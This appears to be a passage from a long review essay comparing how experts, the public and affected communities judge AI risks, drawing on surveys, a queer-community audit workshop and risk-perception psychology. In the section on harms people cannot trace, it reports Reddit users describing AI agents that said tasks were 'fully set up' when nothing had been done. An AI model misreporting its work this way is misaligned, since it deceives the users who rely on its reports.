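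Some answers went beyond a widely used expert list. About 6% of participants worried that AI would damage trust in institutions, such as the medical profession. Fewer than 2% mentioned environmental harm, and few mentioned the working conditions of people who label data. Nor did participants think only of everyday problems, since 5.8% of the answers about misuse mentioned human extinction. (GPT-4 sorted about three-quarters of the answers into categories, so all these percentages are approximate.)

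In the end, 83% of participants said the application they had chosen should be built. The harm they expected from not having it best predicted this decision, while the harm they expected from building it had no statistically clear effect. A harm taxonomy usually leaves out what people lose when a system isn't built, so on its own it cannot show whether the people at risk would prefer not to have the system.

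### Auditing a system as a community

In a community audit, members of a group that a system may harm examine the system together. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, describe a 90-minute workshop that Queer in AI, an organisation of queer people in the field, held at the EurIPS 2025 conference. The 16 participants split into four groups, and each group examined one kind of system:

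- a mental health chatbot for queer young people
- a free chatbot that chooses adverts based on what users tell it
- software that removes sexually explicit images from social media
- the work of labelling hateful posts to train moderation software.

They sorted harms with a scheme called the 4Cs, which researchers had developed for risks to children online. It classifies a harm by a person's relationship to the AI system, so people can use it without knowing how the system works.

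| Category | What it covers | Example from the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What a system produces, labels or promotes | A therapy chatbot repeats clinical language that treats being queer as an illness |
| Conduct | Behaviour that a system enables or makes normal | Advertisers exploit what someone disclosed during a crisis |
| Contact | Connections that a system makes or breaks | Wrongly removed posts cut people off from an online community |
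| Contract | The terms on which people use a system or work on it | Workers label hateful posts for less than $2 an hour |

The groups used worksheets to work through five stages of a system's life, from defining the problem to evaluating the result. In all four cases, participants traced harms to the definition of the problem and the collection of data. With the moderation software, for example, someone had to decide what "sexually explicit" meant before anyone trained a model. If that definition includes drag performances, software that applies it perfectly will remove them, and measuring the software's accuracy will not reveal the harm.

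Participants in the Carnegie Mellon survey rarely mentioned early decisions like these. The workshop's participants may have noticed them because of their experience as queer people, but they also had technical backgrounds, in fields such as language processing, computer vision and AI policy, and their worksheets prompted them with questions such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?" Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the worksheets may have steered the groups towards similar findings. They had no other audit of the same systems for comparison, and they present the workshop as a proof of concept. Running the workshop again with queer people from outside the field, and separately with AI researchers who are not queer, would help to show what the participants' experience as queer people added.

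The paper mixes the groups' observations with statistics from published research, so it is also hard to tell how much of its content came from their 30 minutes of analysis. For instance, the section on mental health chatbots presents participants' worries about untested products alongside a review of 160 chatbot studies, only 16% of which had tested whether the chatbot worked clinically.

The finding about contracts has some independent support. Participants described creators who could not find out why a platform had removed their work, and chatbot users who gave up intimate information under terms they could not understand or negotiate. The Reddit list has a category for wrongful bans, bad moderation and having no human to appeal to, which the MIT taxonomy covers only loosely, under headings such as governance failure. Evidence from two very different methods therefore suggests that people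 mind being unable to contest a decision, as well as the decision itself.

### Who speaks for a group

The workshop on data labelling dealt with workers whom Weidinger and colleagues had left out of their taxonomy. But its participants were conference attendees whom the organisers had not recruited as labellers. The group pointed out that queer labellers in countries where homosexuality is a crime cannot report harm without risking prosecution. The same danger would keep many of them away from a workshop like this one, so the people who know most about a harm may find it hardest to take part.

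Members of a community can also have conflicting interests. The participants who examined the mental health chatbot had serious doubts about it, but recognised that it might do more good than harm for someone who could not safely see a therapist. A teenager in a hostile home might weigh those risks differently from an adult with a career in AI. The organisers did not collect demographic information, so they cannot say which parts of the queer community the 16 participants came from.

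Even large surveys can still miss concerns about rare harms. If a harm falls on one adult in a hundred, a representative survey of 960 people will include about ten of them. The Carnegie Mellon survey would have scattered those ten across 48 versions of the questionnaire, and the averages would have hidden any concern they shared. Balancing a sample by age and ethnicity does not help much when the harm is unrelated to either. Reddit is better suited to rare harms because people who share an unusual experience often gather in the same forum, but the people who post there were not selected to represent anyone else.

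None of these four studies set out to recruit disabled people, data labellers or residents of poorer countries. Their information about these groups is mostly incidental or second-hand. Some Reddit posts complain that automated job interviews don't properly accommodate disabilities, and the workshop's information about Kenyan labellers came from journalism. Both surveys were limited to the United States, and Mun and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through an online platform favours people who are comfortable with technology. A ranking based on these studies would mostly reflect the views of English-speaking internet users.

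### What taking part costs people

Mun's participants spent a median of 25 minutes on the survey and earned $9.67 an hour, or about $4 each. Li and colleagues paid members of the public about $15 an hour. They also paid eight experts, seven of them students, $50 each to check the scenarios. The experts took a median of 45 minutes, so they earned about $67 an hour. Researchers may need to pay more for specialist knowledge, but differences like this also suggest that they put a lower price on evidence from people's own experience.

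People who describe a harm may have to relive it. Hypothetical scenarios are easier on participants, which is partly why Li and colleagues used them, but imagined answers are a poor substitute for first-hand knowledge. Analysing old posts takes none of the writers' time, but they never agreed to take part. Rowe and colleagues accept that posting publicly is not consent to being studied. They paraphrased the posts they used as examples and released only summaries, so that readers could not search for the originals. One of those posts came from someone who had confided in a chatbot as a therapist and was terrified that the conversations would leak.

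Better participation usually takes more of people's time and effort. Pranav and colleagues want developers to involve affected communities from defining the problem through to running the finished system, which is a far bigger commitment than a 90-minute workshop. If many developers did this, small communities could get more requests than they could answer. The members who kept agreeing would probably be those with spare time and an interest in AI, which would make participants even less representative of their communities.

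### Harms that people cannot trace to AI

All these methods depend on people knowing, or being able to imagine, how AI is involved in a harm. A woman whom screening software marks down because of her sex may receive only a rejection. She cannot see how the software scored male applicants, and may not know that the employer used it. Reddit users' complaints about automated hiring are often about the parts they can see, such as interviews conducted by software. Rowe and colleagues note that people find it even harder to connect large-scale harms, such as environmental damage, to a particular AI system.

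Some failures are invisible even to the person using the system. Reddit users described AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that reported success when they had done nothing. One user was repeatedly told that a system was "fully set up" and discovered the truth only by testing it. A user who never tested the system would not have known there was a failure to post about.

People can also blame AI for harm it did not cause. A driver whose earnings fall may suspect the pay algorithm when the real reason is that fewer customers are ordering. Rowe and colleagues therefore treat posts as noisy signals that need further investigation.

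The bioweapon, the biased hiring software and the companion chatbot from the earlier example would therefore leave very different evidence. The chatbot's user, or a grieving family, can read the conversation and see what happened. Rejected applicants usually have no such record, and a biological attack that has not happened has no victims to describe it. A developer who estimated probability from the number of complaints would overestimate the chatbot's risk relative to the other two. The developer could better estimate how often hiring software discriminates by comparing the scores it gives to similar applicants of different sexes or races. Rejected applicants could still help the developer judge severity by describing how much missing out on the job hurt them, which the software's records cannot show.

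## Where experts and the public agree and disagree about AI

Surveys that put similar questions to experts and the public nearly always find the experts more positive about AI. This does not show that the two groups would set different priorities, because they could be disagreeing about the level of the risks, their order, or how much risk is worth accepting for a given benefit. If the public thought every risk on a developer's list was twice as high as the experts did, both groups would still want the developer to start with the same one. If they disagreed about the order, they would want it to start with different risks. If they disagreed only about how much risk the benefits justify, they might agree on the whole list and still argue about whether to release the product.

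Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, collected data on all three kinds of disagreement. The team, at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, such as making political decisions or creating many jobs. Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on how likely each was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how good or bad it would be overall. The team converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. They published a later version in *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

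The 1,100 members of the public were a representative sample of Germans. The team recruited the 119 academic experts through its contacts, published email addresses and word of mouth. Most lived in Germany, and 11 described their knowledge of AI as basic.

### How high the risks are

On average, the experts rated the risk of the scenarios at 19 and the public rated it at 35. The experts also saw more benefit (15, against −5 for the public). But the question was about personal risk, so the experts may have been right that they had less to fear. For the scenario in which AI threatens their own professional future, they rated the risk at −13, while the public rated it at 15. Brauner and colleagues also asked about risk to society, but left those answers out of the preprint's analysis because they correlated so strongly with the personal ones. However, one set of answers can be consistently higher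 than the other even when the two are strongly correlated.

When the question is about society, the gap in perceived risk may disappear. Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI scientists and the public perceived similar levels of risk, but that the scientists saw more benefit. In 2025, Bao, Calice and Brossard published an analysis that sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public into five profiles. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, quote the results:

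| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risk and high benefit) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

About half of each group saw high risk (50% of the scientists and 47% of the public), if the sceptics are people who see high risk and little benefit, as the name suggests. More than 60% of the scientists saw high benefit, compared with about a quarter of the public. These views may predate ChatGPT. Bao finished the dissertation in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and one chapter has almost the same title as the 2025 article, so the two may share their data.

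O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey in June and July 2024. They received usable answers from 4,260 AI researchers in 92 countries and compared some of these answers with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. The difference was greater when the question was only about benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

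The gap also varies from one risk to another. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them, all surveyed in the second half of 2024. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. However, more experts than members of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% compared with 33%). In Pew's chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 51% of experts but only 19% of the public said AI would do a better job than people of driving passengers around.

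The German results on jobs seem to contradict Pew's, but Pew asked about the net effect. The German experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs (57 against 46), and also that it would create many jobs (16 against −31). Someone who expected AI to destroy a million jobs and create a million others would not have answered "fewer" to Pew's question. A taxonomy that lists "job losses" without saying whether it means gross or net losses is likely to cause the same confusion.

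Few newer surveys have asked both groups. According to Rossi's *When experts and the public see AI differently* (2026), Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still relied on Pew's 2024 data for this comparison. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025. They found that 46% of the practitioners and 83% of the public respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society. But they recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange website, and 30% of the public respondents worked in technology, so neither percentage is a good estimate for the wider population. The public may well have become more negative. In *Growing Public Pessimism About AI Contrasts with Expert Optimism*, jcbritton gives second-hand poll figures in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their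 daily lives in March 2026, up from 44% in April 2025.

### Which risks come first

The two German samples agreed much more on how the 71 scenarios ranked than on how high to rate them. Their average ratings of how good or bad each scenario would be had a correlation of 0.855, where 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly. Those ratings reflect benefits as well as risks. The groups' average risk ratings, which the preprint lists for every scenario, have a correlation of about 0.80. The table shows some of the scenarios that one or both groups rated riskiest, and two on which they disagreed.

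| Scenario: within ten years, AI... | Experts' risk rating (rank) | Public's risk rating (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 78 (1st) | 68 (1st) |
| knows everything about me | 74 (2nd) | 61 (6th) |
| determines warfare | 72 (3rd) | 66 (3rd) |
| independently writes news | 70 (4th) | 50 (14th) |
| supervises our private life | 65 (6th) | 67 (2nd) |
| prefers certain groups of people | 62 (7th) | 38 (joint 35th) |
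| decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | 56 (12th) | 58 (7th) |
| administers justice in legal matters | 40 (21st) | 65 (4th) |

Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so their ranking of any one scenario could easily change with a different sample. The difference over AI that prefers certain groups needs particular caution. If real, it might lead a public panel to rank discrimination much lower than an expert panel would. But the two German groups gave almost the same rating to AI that makes hiring decisions, and in Pew's survey 55% of both experts and the public were extremely or very concerned about bias. The difference over courts is more plausible, since the public also saw more risk than the experts in AI making political decisions and deciding on medical treatment. In a 2025 revision of the preprint, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*,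 Brauner and colleagues single out legal and political decisions as points of tension.

The ratings also do not separate severity from probability. The experts gave AI destroying humanity a risk of 31, below the 42 they gave AI writing scientific articles on its own. The difference presumably reflects probability rather than severity, since they rated extinction the least likely of all 71 scenarios. Two groups could therefore give similar risk ratings while disagreeing about both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

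Other surveys find agreement at the top of the list. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to select AI's negative impacts, the three most common choices were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The UK public had chosen the same three in a 2023 survey. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction. Imagining the Digital Future compared a survey of American adults with a non-scientific canvass of experts, and privacy came first for both groups. Some of this agreement may come from the format. People who choose from the same short list have limited room to differ, and O'Donovan and colleagues took their list from the UK public survey.

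Experts and the public disagree most clearly about jobs. Among the experts Pew surveyed, 25% were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public, although 55% of each group were highly concerned about bias. The public was also much more worried than the experts about losing human connection (57% against 37%), while about two-thirds of each group were highly concerned about inaccurate information. An expert panel could probably represent the public fairly well on misinformation, but it would probably give employment and relationships a lower priority than most people would.

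### How much risk counts against benefit

To measure the trade-off, Brauner and colleagues estimated how strongly people's ratings of risk and benefit predicted their overall verdict on AI. Among the experts, a ten-point rise in perceived benefit went with a 6.2-point rise in the verdict, and a ten-point rise in perceived risk went with a 2.0-point fall. Among the public, the rise was 7.0 points and the fall was 3.6. Benefit therefore counted about three times as much as risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public.

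The published figures suggest that the public is more negative about AI than experts are because it sees less benefit and more risk, not because it is less willing to accept risk for the sake of benefits. The experts' average verdict was −4 and the public's was −20. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' formula, which weighs the two as experts do, also gives −20, so the different weights explain essentially none of the average gap. Most of the gap comes from the difference in perceived benefit, which is worth about 14 points with the public's own weights, while the difference in perceived risk is worth about 6.

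These weights are also statistical patterns across people. Nobody asked the participants how much risk they would accept in exchange for a benefit, and their answers might have been quite different from what the weights suggest.

Experts and the public can still disagree about the value of a particular scenario when they see about the same risk in it. They rated the risk of AI destroying many jobs almost identically, at 46 for the experts and 49 for the public, but the experts' overall verdict was close to neutral, at 3, while the public's was −34. The experts saw some benefit in the change and the public saw none. Better forecasts of the labour market might narrow that difference, but part of it probably depends on whether people expect to lose their jobs or to gain from cheaper goods and services.

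### Why AI researchers and risk specialists give different answers

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to describe in their own words what worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the impact on jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. Yet the risk specialists in the 2025 Delphi study thought most of the risks they rated had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

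Much of this difference comes from the questions. A researcher could believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still be most worried about misinformation, which is already happening. The two surveys also covered different outcomes, since a catastrophe in the Delphi study did not have to threaten humanity's existence. The UCL team also divided related worries into separate categories. Alignment and control accounted for another 4% of answers, advanced AI for 2% and human disempowerment for 1%. If nobody's answer fell into more than one of these categories, the combined total would be about 10%, close to the figure for malicious use.

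The number of answers each survey allowed also affects the comparison. Only 4% of the UCL researchers named concentration of power as their main worry, whereas 23.5% of the Delphi experts put it among their top concerns. But Saeri and colleagues allowed three choices from a list, and a list can remind people of problems they would not have thought of themselves. Counting each choice as a third of a vote reduces the Delphi figure to about 8%, or twice the UCL figure rather than six times.

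Differences in wording can change which group seems more worried. Loakman and Lin found that 90% of the public opposed companies training AI on public data without explicit consent, compared with 64% of practitioners. In the UCL comparison, 47% of university researchers wanted companies to have the creator's explicit permission, but only 37% of the UK public did. However, a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Among those who gave an opinion, about half of each group wanted explicit permission.

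The samples were also very different. The UCL team invited people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, including scientists who only apply AI tools in other fields, and about 4% of the 99,516 people invited gave usable answers. The Delphi experts were risk specialists who answered more than a year later, when AI systems were considerably more capable. They were thinking about the next five years, while the UCL question had no time limit. No survey has put the same questions to both groups at the same time, so it is hard to say how much they would disagree if one did. Some disagreement would probably remain, because people who choose to study AI's risks are likely to see them differently from other AI researchers.

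### Minorities within the averages

Averages can hide the concerns of small groups and so make experts and the public seem to agree more than they do. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that Black and Asian people were more worried than the population as a whole about police use of facial recognition. Suppose that a minority makes up 4% of a national sample, and that 60% of its members are worried about a technology, compared with 40% of everyone else. The national figure would be about 41%. If 41% of experts were worried too, experts and the public would appear to agree, but neither figure would reflect the minority's views. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting extra people from the group and reporting their answers separately.

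The expert samples also underrepresent some groups. Pew had too few Black or Hispanic experts to report their views separately, and 81% of the UCL researchers were men. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The overall figure was 56%, and it would have been about 50% with equal numbers of men and women. That is still far above the public's 17%, so the shortage of women explains only a small part of the gap. The imbalance could have a larger effect on the order of priorities, since 8% of women in the UCL survey named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men.

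## Errors and insights in lay judgments of risk

When the public ranks risks differently from experts, it may have the facts wrong, or it may care about things the experts leave out. Psychologists have tried to tell these explanations apart since the 1970s, often by studying how people judge dangers such as strokes, tornadoes and road accidents. Researchers can check people's estimates of these dangers against official death statistics, which is an advantage over studying AI risks.

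### Examples that come easily to mind

The best-known error is the availability effect, in which people judge an event more likely because examples of it come to mind easily. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, explained that ease of recall is a useful clue to frequency because common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. But fame, vividness and recency also make things easier to recall. In one demonstration, people who heard a list of well-known men and women wrongly judged that the sex with the more famous names had more names on the list. The effect also applies to dangers that people have to imagine. They can overestimate the danger of an expedition if they picture many vivid disasters, or underestimate it if they fail to think of the most likely ones.

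*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared people's beliefs about 41 causes of death with American mortality statistics. The researchers asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation whose members they considered unusually well informed, which cause in each pair was more common. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members thought strokes were more common. On average, the students thought accidents were 25 times as common as strokes.

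Other students estimated the number of deaths directly. The table gives some averages from a group who had been told, as a guide, that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
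| Tornado | 90 | 688 |

The students in this study put the number of murders at less than half the true figure, though writers often cite the study as evidence that people exaggerate dramatic dangers such as murder. Their estimate for strokes was only about a twentieth of the true figure. They therefore thought the two were almost equally common, when strokes killed 11 times as many people, a serious mistake for anyone deciding which to tackle first.

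Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. People also gave sensational causes higher estimates than others of similar frequency. The local newspaper had a similar bias. In the 184 days of issues the team checked, it reported murders 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide was more common, and it reported no deaths from diabetes. In a further experiment, people still could not correct their biases after the researchers told them what to avoid.

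The link between news coverage and people's estimates now looks weaker. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data together with later studies of 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. The media gave too much attention to dramatic causes of death in all three countries. But only the Americans overestimated dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones, and the combined data favoured no such tendency by about seven to one. People's estimates matched the number of cases they could recall among family, friends and acquaintances much more closely than they matched media coverage. Pachur compared only how the causes ranked, which could hide some errors in the size of the estimates, and accepts that the media may still affect how much people worry. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that the public's estimates of AI risks simply reflect news coverage.

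### How attention feeds on itself

People also learn about dangers from each other. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a fear can grow as people express it. Those who know little about a danger reasonably take their neighbours' alarm as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Both reactions make the danger more prominent in public discussion, and so more believable to the next person who hears of it. Activists, companies and politicians can start this process deliberately by publicising a striking case.

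Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a dump containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In the late 1970s, local newspapers reported residents' fears about their health, national television took up the story, and people who questioned the danger were accused of helping a cover-up. State and federal leaders agreed to move more than 900 families. In 1980, Congress passed a law to clean up such sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work. Later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. Poor diet and lack of exercise killed about 300,000 Americans a year, by Kuran and Sunstein's figures, but received almost no attention as national problems.

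Kuran and Sunstein admit that a vivid story like theirs exploits the reader's own availability effect. They also accept that campaigns to raise alarm about a risk often do good by forcing people to discuss a neglected problem, and they count the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades. But justified and unjustified alarms can look much the same while they are spreading. Kuran and Sunstein therefore wanted to protect civil servants from public pressure, although that proposal also raises the question of who should decide.

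### What lay people count besides deaths

Another line of research starts from the idea that people may mean more than deaths when they call a technology risky. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) explain in *What makes risk acceptable?* that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied the qualities of a risk, whereas other researchers had concentrated on its possible outcomes and their probabilities. In this psychometric approach, people rate each hazard on scales such as how much they dread it, how familiar it is and how far those exposed can control it, and researchers look for the ratings that best predict concern. People tend to worry more about hazards that are dreaded, unfamiliar and hard to control. The researchers aimed to create a kind of taxonomy that would sort hazards by how people react to them.

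In the most famous comparison, which covered 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. League members ranked X-rays 22nd, and experts ranked them 7th. The experts' ratings followed annual deaths closely, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.62 for League members and 0.50 for students.

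Slovic thinks the experts were using a narrower definition of risk. Lay people also care whether a danger could kill thousands at once, whether its victims chose it, and whether it threatens future generations. If so, telling them the annual death toll will not change their minds, and there is no obvious reason it should. Friedman (2019), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, similarly argues that Americans' priorities among 100 public risks mainly reflect judgments about the victims rather than mistakes about how large the risks are.

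But some of what lay people consider beyond a normal year's death toll is a matter of fact. Four things together predicted the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95): their estimates of deaths in a normal year, how many times more deaths they expected in a disastrous year, their dread of the hazard, and how severe they thought its effects were. Dread may express a value that experts should not correct, but either lay people or experts can be wrong about how many people a reactor accident would kill.

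AI risks vary on the same qualities. A biological weapon made with AI is unfamiliar, dreadful and beyond its victims' control, while most people who talk to a companion chatbot choose to do so and soon get used to it. The psychometric approach therefore predicts more public concern about the weapon than the expected number of deaths justifies, and less about the chatbot. It might also explain why the German public in Brauner's survey saw much more risk in AI that administers justice than the experts did, since a defendant has little control over a court.

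### Do these qualities cause the concern?

Margolis, in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, accepted that these ratings correlate with concern but doubted that they cause it. People who already feel that something is dangerous will naturally say they dread it and distrust anyone who calls it safe. Trust is his clearest case. Polls showed that Americans still trusted scientists and doctors, yet reassuring reports from panels of these experts did little to calm fears about nuclear waste. This suggests that people distrusted the panels because they could not believe the reassurance.

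He also complained that the list of qualities could explain anything. One widely used version had 19 items, and both identifiable victims and scientific uncertainty about who might be harmed could count as reasons for worry. "Voluntary" was just as flexible. Drunk drivers kill far more people than pesticide residues do, and nobody volunteers to share the road with them, but people worry more about the residues.

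Margolis thought the oddest thing about the list was that it left out expected deaths. He took this as a sign that the other items were rationalisations, because nearly everyone who calls something risky means that it might hurt people. But he goes too far in describing worry and expected deaths as essentially uncorrelated, since correlations of 0.50 to 0.62 are far from zero. His point is stronger for radiation and chemicals, where Slovic himself reported little relationship between experts' assessments and public concern.

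Margolis's explanation is that people often notice only one side of a choice. A precaution reduces a danger but also has drawbacks, and either the benefit or the drawbacks can be "off-screen".

| | People notice what the precaution costs | People do not notice the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **People notice the danger** | They weigh one against the other | "Better safe than sorry" |
| **People do not notice the danger** | "Waste not, want not" | Indifference |

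On this account, experts and the public disagree when they notice different things, even if they share the same values. If so, public opinion should change sharply once people see what they would give up for a precaution. Margolis's example is saccharin, an artificial sweetener that American regulators proposed to ban because it counted as a carcinogen under their usual standards. The sweetener was no safer than before, but people could now see what they were about to lose, and they put intense pressure on Congress to stop the ban.

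Some of the evidence on AI fits Margolis's view. In Brauner's survey, most of the gap between the experts' and the public's verdicts came from the benefits they saw, not the risks. After describing what people would lose without an AI system, most of Mun's participants wanted it built, although they might have wanted that anyway. A better test would describe the same risks to everyone and the lost benefits to only half. If the public's severity scores then moved close to the experts', a developer would have less reason to treat the original scores as an expression of values. If a large gap remained, Slovic's reading would be more plausible.

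### Which AI risks the news covers

News coverage shows which AI risks people are most likely to hear about. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 36,793 descriptions of AI's negative impacts in 12,385 articles, and sorted them into the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy. The table shows how the share of articles covering a domain varied by country.

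| MIT domain | Highest share | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | South Africa, 44.6% | Israel, 25.1% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Australia, 38.6% | United States, 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Israel, 25.9% | India, 15.5% |
| Misinformation | Australia, 21.9% | Israel, 15.4% |

The least covered domain was human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance on AI and the loss of human agency, at 9.3% of articles. The articles predate the wave of Reddit posts about discontinued AI companions in 2025 and 2026, so journalists may be giving the domain more attention now.

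*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that news coverage across 27 countries focused most on societal risks, followed by risks to legal rights. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of environmental risks.

In the United States, 36.1% of articles in outlets that a fact-checking website rated as right-biased covered discrimination and toxicity, compared with 24.9% in left-biased outlets. The two groups often described opposite problems. Right-biased outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was skewed against conservatives. Left-biased outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition. Two people who tell a pollster they are "very concerned" about AI bias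 may therefore want developers to test for quite different things, and a change that satisfies one may be what the other objects to.

These figures leave out most paywalled news, and right-biased outlets supplied only about 460 of the American articles. They also cannot show whether coverage is out of proportion, because AI harms have no equivalent of mortality statistics. They don't show that coverage causes concern, either. *Precautions against What?* (Sunstein, 2005) argues that availability helps explain why nations fear different things. But editors also choose stories that their readers already care about. Margolis describes a lorry carrying low-level nuclear waste that got stuck under a New York overpass in 1986. Nobody was hurt and nothing leaked. It made the news only because people were already afraid of the cargo.

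### Learning or suggestibility

An event at Harvard in March 2026 provides more direct evidence of how people's estimates respond to what they hear. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions and objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and the audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

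Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 did not change their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one, from 40–60% to 60–80%.

The audience was also far from typical, so its median answer of 50% before the talk is weak evidence of what the general public thinks. These people had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and only about half of the 180 who came completed both surveys. Their starting median was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though the researchers' survey differed in wording and date.

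The changes within the audience are more informative. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares see this as people updating their beliefs, and point out that those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Their interpretation fits the pattern, since newcomers have the most to learn and should therefore change their estimates the most.

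But a suggestible audience would behave in much the same way. Newcomers know the fewest counterarguments, and a persuasive speaker can make people both wrong and confident. Before the event, people gave similar estimates regardless of how much they knew. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher estimates than those who knew more. If learning means thinking more like well-informed people, this change was in the wrong direction, although the views of ten self-described experts are a poor standard of truth.

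Repeating the event with an equally good speaker who thinks the risk is small would help to show whether the speaker or the evidence changed newcomers' estimates. If their estimates fell by as much as they rose at Harvard, the speaker probably mattered more. A second survey some months later would show whether the change lasted. Until someone does this, an organisation that consults the public about AI should be wary of briefing participants with a single speaker, whatever that speaker believes.

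### Slow and hidden harms

The availability effect also leads people to neglect dangers with few memorable examples. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* says people fear fine particles in the air less than scientists think they should, because the pollution is chronic and few people know about it. The students who thought diabetes killed about 2,000 Americans a year, when it killed nearly 39,000, made the same kind of mistake.

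Many AI harms develop gradually, like diabetes, rather than suddenly, like a tornado. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may lose a skill over ten years without anything going wrong on a particular day. The Carnegie Mellon survey found that people also tend to overlook failures that begin when a company designs a system or collects its data.

A harm can be large in total but too small for any one person to notice. Suppose hiring software cuts women's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. A woman who applies for 50 jobs can expect 4.5 interviews instead of 5, a difference she couldn't distinguish from bad luck. Across a million applications from women, that adds up to 10,000 lost interviews. Because no applicant can tell that she was harmed, there are no personal stories for journalists to report or other people to remember, and a survey of the applicants might find little concern.

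### Whether experience helps

Direct experience seems to improve people's judgment of common dangers. Lichtenstein and colleagues summarise research by geographers, which found that people judged natural hazards more accurately if the last disaster was recent or the hazard affected their livelihood. Pachur found that the deaths people could recall among those they knew matched the true ranking of causes of death by frequency somewhat better than media coverage did. By this reasoning, delivery riders should be good judges of how often a pay algorithm cuts their earnings, at least if they can tell that the algorithm was responsible.

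Experience can also falsely reassure people. Almost every driver can remember a near miss, yet Margolis notes that Americans who never objected to seat belts on planes resisted them in cars for a generation. Thousands of uneventful journeys probably made the danger feel remote. Someone who has had hundreds of pleasant conversations with a chatbot may likewise struggle to believe that it could encourage a user to self-harm.

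A person's own circle is too small a sample for judging how common rare harms are. If a harm happens to one person in 1,000 each year and everyone knows 150 others, about 86% of people will not know anyone who suffered it that year, and may conclude that it hardly ever happens. The other 14% will know at least one victim, which suggests a rate of at least one in 150, more than six times the true rate. The average of everyone's estimates would be about right, even though hardly any individual estimate would be close.

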